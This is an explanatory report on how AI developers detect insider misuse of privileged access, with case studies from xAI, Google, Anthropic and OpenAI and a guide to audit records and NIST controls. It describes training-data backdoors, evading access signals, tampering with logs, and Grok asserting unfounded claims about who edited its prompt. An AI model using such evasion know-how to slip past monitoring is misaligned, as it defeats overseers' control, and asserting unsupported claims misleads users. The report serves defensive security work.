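# Detecting unusual privileged access by staff at AI developers

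## What privileged staff can reach, and the three signals

Detecting unusual privileged access is part of insider-risk work, the branch of security that deals with harm from people an organisation has already given access. A security team records who reached its sensitive systems, when, and with whose approval, and investigates unusual entries. Banks and hospitals have long done this. Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, face the same problem, but some of their assets are unusual. They have files that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and fit on a few disks, and working models that lack the safeguards of the public version.

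An operator is an employee, contractor or member of a partner's staff who runs or administers AI systems or their infrastructure. Privileged access lets its holder read, copy or change sensitive systems in ways ordinary users cannot. The meaning of "insider" is less settled. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, recounts that Britain's National Protective Security Authority used to reserve the word for people who exploit their legitimate access or intend to. Since 2023 the authority has applied it to anyone who has or once had authorised access, and has called those who pose a danger "insider threats". The paper keeps the older sense. The newer one suits a monitoring programme better because it includes honest people, who make up nearly everyone in the records.

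### What operators can reach

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights matter more than the other parts because a thief who has them skips the computing bill, the data and the research. The thief needs only the hardware to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the thief could also remove any remaining protections, without facing the legal and commercial pressures that restrain the developer. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a copy takes time to move and shows up in network traffic.

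Checkpoints are copies of the weights that engineers save partway through training. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model and may predate its safety training, yet it tends to be kept in research storage, where more people can open it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to count everyone who can reach weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. This is sensible because securing the main store does little to protect forgotten copies elsewhere.

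The main worry with training code and data is sabotage. Someone who can write to the training pipeline can plant a trigger, an input pattern that makes the finished model misbehave, while the model otherwise acts normally. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, notes that an insider can do this, or poison a training set, without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. Delaney and colleagues add that a saboteur could corrupt the evaluations, or the AI graders that help to train the next model, so that the damage compounds from one generation to the next. Access records are a poor defence against sabotage because a saboteur may only have to submit a change to code they already edit every day, whereas a thief has to move a large file.

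A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of every user's conversation. One edit changes the model's behaviour for millions of people without retraining. The person who makes it may sincerely think it an improvement, but the harm is that nobody approved it. Safety filters raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate models that read the inputs and outputs of its chatbot Claude and block help with biological weapons. Vetted customers can obtain exemptions from some of this blocking. A staff member who manages the list of exemptions could add an accomplice to it without changing the model.

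Staff can also reach internal models. Developers use their strongest systems in-house for weeks or months before release, if they release them at all. Delaney and colleagues recount that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some internal versions are "helpful-only", meaning they lack the usual safety filters. These versions have legitimate uses. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial with one to measure how much it helped people with virology protocols. But an operator who can query such a model with nobody reading the exchanges can misuse it without stealing anything. Querying, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reading the weights are separate powers. Delaney and colleagues recommend counting how many people have each one, and how many can use models with reduced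 filters.

### The three signals

At a hypothetical developer, 400 people hold some kind of privileged access. Thirty are on the roster for model weights, and the other 370 run training jobs, edit system prompts, maintain filters or test internal models. A roster is the current list of people who hold a named role, meaning a role the company lists as allowed to use a given system.

A signal is an observed fact that makes misuse more likely but does not prove it. Security teams at AI developers can watch for three signals.

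- **Access at unusual hours.** An operator reaches a sensitive system at a time that does not fit the baseline, the record of normal behaviour for that person or team. An engineer who has worked weekday daytimes for a year opens the checkpoint store at ten past three on a Sunday morning. A training run had crashed and she was on call.
- **Elevated access outside its approved window.** Elevation is a temporary grant of more access than a person normally holds, and the access window is its approved start and end. An engineer has permission from two until six in the afternoon to copy a checkpoint to a test cluster. At nine the session is still reading files, because the copy ran slowly and nobody closed it.
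- **Access by people outside the named roles.** Someone who is not on the roster gets in anyway. This can happen because an account's entitlement, meaning what the system technically lets it do, may differ from what the roster allows. A researcher moves to a product team in March and comes off the weights roster. In May a script she wrote last year, still running under her account, opens the weights store.

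All three examples have innocent explanations, and so will most real ones. Four hundred people working 20 days a month work 8,000 person-days. Suppose, generously, that only one innocent person-day in a hundred sets off any signal. That gives 80 alerts a month, where an alert is a signal, or a combination of signals, that goes to a person for review. If one of the 400 is a thief and trips a signal on two separate days, two alerts in 82 concern misuse. Even in that month, a reviewer who starts from suspicion will be wrong about nearly every alert, and in an ordinary month there is no thief at all. How often operators steal weights is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though companies have little reason to publicise a theft and may not notice one.

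Some innocent cases are the company's fault rather than the operator's. Off-roster access often means that a manager forgot to update a list or that an administrator never removed an old permission, but the alert names the person who used the access.

Stolen accounts pose a different problem, because logs record what an account did, and an intruder who has taken over an engineer's laptop or login appears in them as that engineer. RAND treated dishonest employees and stolen accounts together because controls against dishonest employees also work against attackers who masquerade as employees. A login at three in the morning could be the engineer fixing a crash, the engineer stealing, or someone in another time zone using her credentials. A careful intruder will work during the engineer's normal hours and trigger no alert for unusual login times.

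The same gap exists for a careful insider. If one of the 30 people on the weights roster copies files at eleven on a Tuesday, inside an approved window, none of the three signals is triggered. The absence of an alert, like an alert itself, is therefore weak evidence of whether someone has done something wrong.

### Whom the public frameworks cover

Published security standards differ on whether they promise protection against insiders like those 30. RAND's 2024 report gave the field its first common scale, with five security levels from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them, along with cybercrime syndicates, and its measures include an insider-threat programme, interfaces that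 make weights hard to copy, and fewer people with authorised access to the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The invented developer, with 30, would roughly meet the stricter limit.

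That scale covered only the theft of weights. In July 2026 a RAND team extended the approach to the techniques and design know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five insight security levels. Insider-risk controls again start at the third, together with formal classification and compartments that keep any one person from seeing everything. Know-how is hard to guard because it isn't contained in a single file. It can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and an access log records neither. The two highest levels therefore extend into employees' private lives, with intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights deserve this protection.

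Anthropic's May 2025 security standard, AI Safety Level 3, covered "basic" insiders and put "sophisticated" ones out of scope. The definitions depend on access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access, while a basic insider has neither. By that test, all 30 people on the invented developer's roster are sophisticated. So is anyone who triggers the out-of-window signal on a weights system, since only someone who could request temporary access can exceed its time limit. Anthropic did place controls on these people, including a rule that a second person must authorise each request, but it declined to claim that its defences would hold against them. It repeated the exclusion in a February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, saying that such a defence needed investments "beyond what we've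 currently achieved".

By July Anthropic was recommending a much stricter standard for the whole industry. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speeds up AI progress, the developer should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. The case must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products and for unauthorised changes to models. It would probably require an internal usage policy, and enough separation, control or monitoring to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it. Including the CEO matters in practice because security teams usually report indirectly to the CEO, whose access they would have to question.

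Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to this recommendation unilaterally. It has a narrower plan to log all critical AI development activity in one place and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Other developers have promised less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have made no public security commitments.

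California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets limited legal requirements. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's public archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". They must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. As Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for these practices. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts as a critical safety incident only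 if it results in death or bodily injury, so on the face of that definition, a developer that catches an operator with a copied model would not have to report the theft.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. It is voluntary, and following it is one way for a provider to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety and security chapter. Signatories agree to run background checks on staff and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access, train people to recognise and report insider threats, check training data for tampering, and periodically test the integrity of personnel. They must keep a register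 of every place that holds the weights and set alerts for copies to devices the company doesn't manage. Only people who need access to weights may have it, and the provider must review that access at least every six months. That review is the Code's nearest equivalent to the roster signal, though a company could comply with a roster that is five months out of date. The Code's security appendix doesn't cover what time of day people use their access or when a temporary grant should end.

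## How misuse of access at AI companies came to light

No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so outsiders cannot study how one gets caught. Five other episodes are public in enough detail to show what exposed them and roughly how long that took. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, who is appealing. xAI itself described the edits to its Grok chatbot, and Anthropic itself described misuse of access by contractors. The claims against Xuechen Li, formerly of xAI, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, are still allegations. The five episodes do not include disputes over how staff shared information, such as OpenAI's contested dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

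### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. Twice in three months, someone changed its system prompt without approval.

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included a new instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved.

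None of the three signals is visible here. Babuschkin didn't say what time the edit was made. The employee evidently had the technical permission to edit the prompt but not a colleague's approval, so a log of who opened the prompt would probably have shown an ordinary edit.

The change came to light because xAI had left Grok's instructions open to read, and several people on X pointed out the new line. Babuschkin said the company reverted it immediately and that the system was "working as it should". That is fair as a description of the correction, but a colleague should have reviewed the change before it went live. xAI did not publish the time of the edit, so it is not known how long the change was live.

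The second change came at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI described the change as an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the company's code review.

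The bypassed review is much better evidence of wrongdoing than the hour of the edit, although this time the hour looks suspicious. xAI did not say who made the edit, where that person was or what hours they usually worked, so an outsider cannot tell whether 3:15 was unusual for them. The clock time is also uncertain, because California was on daylight time in May. If xAI meant "PST" literally, it was 4:15 in California.

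Again, users noticed first, because the replies were public and obviously out of place. xAI posted its explanation the next day and did not mention any internal alert. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss. These measures did not include monitoring who opens the prompt and when.

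Grok generated replies to users saying that "some rogue employee" had tampered with its instructions. The chatbot had no evident means of knowing who edited its prompt, so this claim adds nothing to xAI's statement, which did not identify anyone.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on training Grok. The company sued him on 28 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that he sold about $7 million of company stock, received the last of the cash on Friday 25 July, and copied trade secrets onto his own devices that day. He resigned the following Monday, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.

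The published summary of the reported allegations against Li mentions none of the three signals: access at a strange hour, under an expired grant, or to a system closed to him. He belonged to the team that built the product. The suspicious facts are the destination of the files and the timing, with a stock sale and a resignation on either side of a weekend. The log of the system he allegedly copied from would not show the sale or the resignation. Honest engineers often sell stock and resign, so these events are suspicious only alongside a large transfer to a personal device.

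xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and 14 days after he resigned. If someone had checked his recent transfers on the day he gave notice, the gap might have been three days. The delay mattered because, by xAI's account, he still controlled the accounts involved. The company alleges that on 11 August, the day it found the copying, he changed the password on an account holding some of the material. It also says that he later admitted the theft in two meetings and a handwritten note, with a criminal defence lawyer present.

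Those are xAI's descriptions of what Li said and did. On 2 September a federal judge granted a temporary restraining order against him. Li's lawyer had conceded that an order would come but objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), that some of its terms might force Li to incriminate himself. Such an order preserves the status quo while a case proceeds and does not decide whether Li took anything.

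xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. On 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets. OpenAI maintains that he never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reported. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, and it left open what Li himself did.

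### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train large AI models. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The Wire China, which covered his trial, reported a total of more than 14,000 pages, of which the government said 2,425 contained trade secrets about chips and the systems that link thousands of them. Meanwhile he negotiated a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

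According to the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding's job authorised him to see confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the models that ran on them. He therefore had little need to break into anything, and checking his access against a staff roster would not have flagged him. The closest sign that he was reaching beyond his role came on 28 December 2023, two days after he resigned, when he tried to open a series of internal documents and was denied access to some of them.

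Unusual hours might have been a slightly better warning sign. The indictment dates his first upload to 21 May 2022 and the upload that Google eventually noticed to 2 December 2023, both Saturdays. But many engineers work on Saturdays, and Google's security staff reacted to the files themselves.

Ding's location was another clue. Prosecutors described a Google system that compares where an employee badges into a building with where that employee's network connection comes from, and alerts a security team if they differ. While Ding was in China in late 2023, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office. His laptop's network address should have revealed this, but The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch. The intern testified that swiping for colleagues was not uncommon after Google's 2023 return-to-office policy. If so, mismatches may have been too common for anyone to investigate.

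Google caught Ding once, after he uploaded 66 files in December. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding by video in China. Ding said he had no plans to leave and, according to the indictment, that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. Nobody at Google yet knew that Ding had uploaded hundreds of other files earlier.

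Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google suspended his access within about an hour. Its investigators then went through his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, and camera footage showed the other employee scanning Ding's badge. Ding still entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

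Google found Ding's first upload more than 19 months after he made it. At the trial, Google's security staff attributed the delay to the volume of monitoring data and to Ding's use of copying and pasting. One monitoring system records about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, testified that copying and pasting removed details such as author identifiers and source folders, which the monitoring tool used to recognise sensitive documents. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's insider-threat work "horrific".

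The volume explanation is only partly convincing. It accounts for why nobody noticed the uploads as they happened, but investigators found the evidence in the same logs soon after the tip by searching for a name they also had on 8 December.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge said that the standard range of zero to six months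 did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding's lawyers had argued that the files were personal notes, and The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence he had passed the alleged secrets to anyone. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

### Contractors with access to Anthropic's models

AI developers pay data-labelling vendors, outside firms whose workers write and rate conversations used to train models. A few contractors at such vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report on 14 August 2026, which The Next Web summarised in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models they used was Mythos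 Preview, running without its biological-weapons filters.

Of the five cases, this one shows the clearest mismatch between role and access. The contractors were legitimate workers, but the key gave them access to models outside their role. Comparing the keys that queried Mythos Preview with the people assigned to it might have found them, if Anthropic could tie each key to a person. That would have been difficult, because the platforms were open to roughly 50,000 people vetted by the vendors rather than Anthropic, and a misapplied flag had switched off some of the logging.

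A tip from outside exposed the contractors in April 2026. The route had been open for several weeks without Anthropic's knowledge, and Mythos Preview had been reachable through it for about two of those weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

According to Anthropic, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. The Next Web's article includes no account from the contractors and does not describe what they asked the models to do. The claim that they used the models outside their assigned work rests on Anthropic's word, and harmful use has not been established.

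### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, an engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations. Prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, in a conference room that OpenAI's leaders used. OpenAI called the device sophisticated. Prosecutors described it as a small microcontroller with a microphone, and Amazon lists the model for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*.

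The complaint also covers his use of an internal AI tool, which the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat dates to between 17 August and 16 September 2026. In that period he allegedly asked the tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff, and for a list of the day's meetings in a particular room. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, prosecutors said in later filings that he had repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

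If the allegations are right, the role signal involved physical access to a room rather than a login. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. Security cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near it nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, but the room itself had no camera at the time.

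The searches are harder to classify. Alfozan was apparently entitled to use the tool, and it is normal for an employee to ask where a meeting takes place. An assistant that can search a company's calendars and messages gives ordinary staff access to a great deal of information, and a list of permitted users doesn't help distinguish curiosity from reconnaissance when almost everyone is on it. Someone would have to read the questions, which is much more intrusive than checking who logged in. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

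OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September, during what Antena 3 calls a routine check. The company says it used its own models to work out what the device was and who had planted it. It then put a camera in the room, which prosecutors say recorded Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day he left a bag in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, identification and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

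According to the Justice Department's dates, he installed the device around 28 September, about two days before the check found it. If later allegations hold up, the misuse began weeks earlier. Prosecutors now say his devices contained 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings that he recorded over about three weeks in September. The first alleged search took place 44 days before the check. In the published accounts, the searches came to light only after staff had found the recorder.

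The case has narrowed since the arrest, when senior officials spoke of national security. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors told the court in November they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond and remarked that there was "no spy story" at present. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a prosecutor told the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. An engineer may hold such material for work, so its presence does not establish theft. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, and the defence plans to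 ask for a delay.

### What exposed them, and what the sample leaves out

| Case | Standing | Signal present | What exposed it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | xAI's own account | None visible | Users who read the open prompt | Not public |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI's own account | Unusual hour, perhaps | Users who saw the replies | About a day |
| Li, xAI | Allegation | None reported | Routine log review | 17 days |
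| Ding, Google | Convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing | Refused requests, at the very end | Outside tip, after Google had closed an earlier alert | Over 19 months |
| Contractors, Anthropic | Anthropic's own account | Outside named role | Outside tip | Several weeks |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegation, not-guilty plea | Outside named role (a meeting room) | Routine physical check | Two days from alleged installation, 44 from first alleged search |

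Tips, users and routine checks exposed most of these cases. No public account attributes any of the discoveries to an alert about access at an odd hour or an off-roster login, and none of the cases is known to involve an expired access window. This is only weak evidence that the three signals are nearly useless.

Public cases can't show whether tips catch more misuse than alerts do, because of how cases become public. A chatbot misbehaves in front of millions of people, a company sues, prosecutors bring charges, or a developer chooses to publish. An alert that stops misuse early leads to none of these. Suppose a developer catches ten people in a year. Alerts stop eight of them before any file leaves the company, which removes their access and says nothing. Tips expose the other two after several months, and both end up in court. The public sees only those two cases, both found through tips.

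The five cases also exclude misuse that nobody noticed, which companies can't count any better than outsiders can. After finding a separate gap in its safeguards on the contractor platforms, Anthropic wrote that there was probably a greater chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us". The cases therefore can't be used to calculate a detection rate for any method, and the delays in the table cover only misuse that someone eventually found.

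The sample is biased, but it confirms that an insider with legitimate access can take files without triggering any of the three signals. Ding took most of his files from systems he was allowed to use, and if xAI is right, so did Li. A developer that watched only hours, windows and rosters would probably have missed both. It also needs someone to read messages from outsiders and a routine check of what departing staff have recently copied.

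Tips and logs also revealed different things at Google. Investigators learned from the tip that an employee had a start-up in Beijing, which is a breach of contract and perhaps nothing more. They discovered the theft because Google still had records of his uploads from a year and a half earlier.

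## The records needed before access can be called unusual

Old upload logs were enough to reconstruct what Ding took from Google, but detecting the three signals takes other records too. The security team can't call a session late without knowing when its approval expired, or call someone an outsider without a dated list of who belongs. Those facts are usually in a personnel database, an on-call calendar and a ticket queue, and the team has to join them to the logs before it can judge a login.

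### The six records to join

1. An inventory of sensitive systems. It lists every place that holds weights, checkpoints, training code, system prompts, filters or internal models, with an owner for each. Nobody will monitor a system that is missing from it. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 that, as The Next Web quotes it admitting later, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Those platforms had by then run without biological-weapons filters for nine months.
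2. Staff identities. Every operator, contractors included, has one entry that ties together all the accounts, keys and devices the person uses. It also gives their team, usual location, and joining and leaving dates.
3. Rosters with dates. A reviewer needs the roster as it stood at the moment of access. The researcher who left the weights roster in March had every right to the files she opened in February, and a list of current names would make those sessions look improper too.
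4. Elevation requests and approvals. Each entry has the requester, the system, the justification, the approver, and the start and end of the access window.
5. On-call schedules and change tickets. These explain much of the work that people do at odd hours. Engineers swap shifts informally, so the schedule has to show who actually worked the shift.
6. Session logs. These show which account did what, on which system, from which device, and how much data it moved. Software produces them automatically, so it is tempting to start here, but a team that does so collects millions of events with nothing to compare them to.

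### One access, field by field

An engineer at the hypothetical developer with 400 operators opened the checkpoint store at 3:10 a.m. on a Sunday. Her joined record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Engineer 2041, employee, training infrastructure team | Staff identities |
| Acting for | Herself | Session log |
| What | Read the last checkpoint of a crashed training run, successfully | Session log |
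| Where | Checkpoint store, most sensitive tier, from her company laptop in San Francisco | Inventory and session log |
| When, UTC | Sunday 15 November 2026, 11:10 to 11:52 | Session log |
| When, local | 03:10 to 03:52 | Session log and staff identities |
| Role | On the checkpoint roster since 2 June 2026 | Roster |
| Approval | Request 7713, which the duty manager approved at 11:04 UTC for 11:05 to 13:05 | Elevation records |
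| Reason | On call that night; ticket 9120, training run crashed at 10:51 UTC | On-call schedule and tickets |
| Data moved | 1.8 terabytes to the training cluster, none to her laptop | Session log |

Software builds the record by starting with the account and time in the session log. It finds the person who held that account, then the roster entry, elevation and shift that cover that time. The ticket number is part of the elevation request, so if an engineer leaves it out, the software cannot link the session to a ticket.

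The record needs both UTC and local time. UTC, the world's reference clock, puts events from different systems into one order, and local time shows whether the hour was odd for the person. In winter, 11:10 UTC is 3:10 a.m. in San Francisco and 11:10 a.m. in London. The software should work out local time from the date and the person's location, because daylight saving changes the offset from UTC twice a year. The systems' clocks must also agree. If the checkpoint store's clock ran ten minutes slow, the engineer's session would appear to start at 11:00, five minutes before her window opened.

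From the session log alone, a reviewer would see an account copying 1.8 terabytes in the middle of the night. Almost all the evidence that the copying was innocent comes from the other five records. If the on-call calendar failed to load that night, an honest repair would look much like a theft. The record should therefore distinguish "no approval exists" from "the lookup failed", since only the first counts against the engineer. The data's destination should also have its own entry, because training clusters read whole checkpoints every day, whereas there is rarely a reason to copy one to a laptop.

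### Four NIST controls and their blanks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. US federal agencies must follow it. A private AI developer may adopt it voluntarily or because a government contract requires it.

Control AU-3 requires an audit record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. That covers most of the rows that come from the session log. It leaves out the approval, the reason, and the person on whose behalf an account acted. A developer needs all three, and can add them under AU-3(1), an optional extension that lets an organisation define its own fields.

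AC-6(9) calls for logging the use of privileged functions. NIST's examples of these, given in a neighbouring control, include creating accounts, managing encryption keys and altering security controls. They do not include reading files, although stealing weights involves reading a very large amount of data. A developer that took the examples literally could log every new account and miss the copying of a model. It has to decide for itself to also treat as privileged reading weights, editing a system prompt, changing a filter exemption and querying an unfiltered model.

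AC-2(11) and AC-2(12) come closest to the three signals, and NIST leaves each organisation to fill in the details of both. Under AC-2(11), an organisation chooses which accounts to restrict and enforces conditions on their use. NIST suggests limits on days, times of day or duration. Under AC-2(12), an organisation decides what counts as atypical use, monitors accounts for it, and reports it to people the organisation chooses. NIST's examples are access at times or from places that do not fit a person's normal pattern, and it warns that such monitoring can expose private facts about staff. It recommends these two controls only for its highest-impact category of system, which would surely include systems that hold model weights.

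The invented developer might fill in the blanks as follows. Accounts that can read weights work only inside an approved window of at most four hours. The insider-risk team receives an alert if such an account reads weights outside the window, while its holder is off the roster, or at an hour that fits neither the holder's baseline nor an on-call shift. Alerts about the insider-risk team's own accounts go to the general counsel. Another company could define atypical use as a login from an embargoed country, send the reports to a mailbox that nobody reads, and still formally satisfy the same control. A certificate that a developer meets AC-2(12) is therefore of little use to anyone who hasn't seen how the developer filled in the blanks.

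### How records fail

If five engineers administer the checkpoint store through one shared login, the log can't show which of them used it during a theft. The usual remedy is to make each engineer sign in personally before switching to the shared account, so that the log records both names. An API key used by several people or programs has the same weakness and is easier to steal. Anthropic has seen misuse of stolen credentials among its business customers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Such misuse is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary by itself, and only the pattern over time is unusual.

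Standing access, meaning permission that never expires, weakens the records because its holder never has to ask for access. There is no request, justification or time window to match to the session, so out-of-window access cannot be detected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but gives no figures. The automated accounts matter as much as the human ones, since a script can run for years after people have forgotten who wrote it.

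Administrators who run a logging system can often edit its logs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, include tampering with monitoring data in their list of attacks on applications built on language models. One defence is to copy every entry at once to a second system with different administrators. Another is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data changes the whole fingerprint. The logging system computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

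h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

In a hash-chained log, altering entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An administrator could recompute them all, so the system should send its latest fingerprint every few minutes to a machine he doesn't control, where the old and new values would disagree. Anthropic now uses a related check on different data, signing all the text its models produce internally, and reports that this has caught one harmless integrity fault. A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged, so it stays intact if an administrator switches logging off first.

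A short retention period can delete the records an investigation needs. If Google had deleted its logs after a year, it would have lost roughly the first seven months of Ding's uploads, and with only 30 days of logs it would have seen little beyond the December files it already knew about. Anthropic now keeps customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, because the most sophisticated misuse spreads across many tasks, sessions and accounts. Help Net Security points out that the company argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but doesn't argue that 30 days is the right number. Staff access records should be kept much longer, and they take up little space. If 400 operators each generated 500 events a day on sensitive systems, at two kilobytes an event, a year's records would come to about 146 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the checkpoint in the table. Staff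 privacy is a larger concern than storage, since the company would hold years of detail about employees' working habits.

### Eleven months without flags at Anthropic

Missing logs are the hardest failure to notice, because the review queue is empty whether nothing was flagged or nothing was recorded. This happened on the human-feedback platforms that Anthropic's labelling contractors use. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological-weapons filters on all traffic there, along with the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic said, as quoted by The Next Web, that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The platforms carried roughly 133 million exchanges in that time.

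Anthropic could check afterwards only because it had kept the raw transcripts. One of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because people read only 92 transcripts, all of which Sonnet 5 had flagged, and so would not have seen any misuse it missed.

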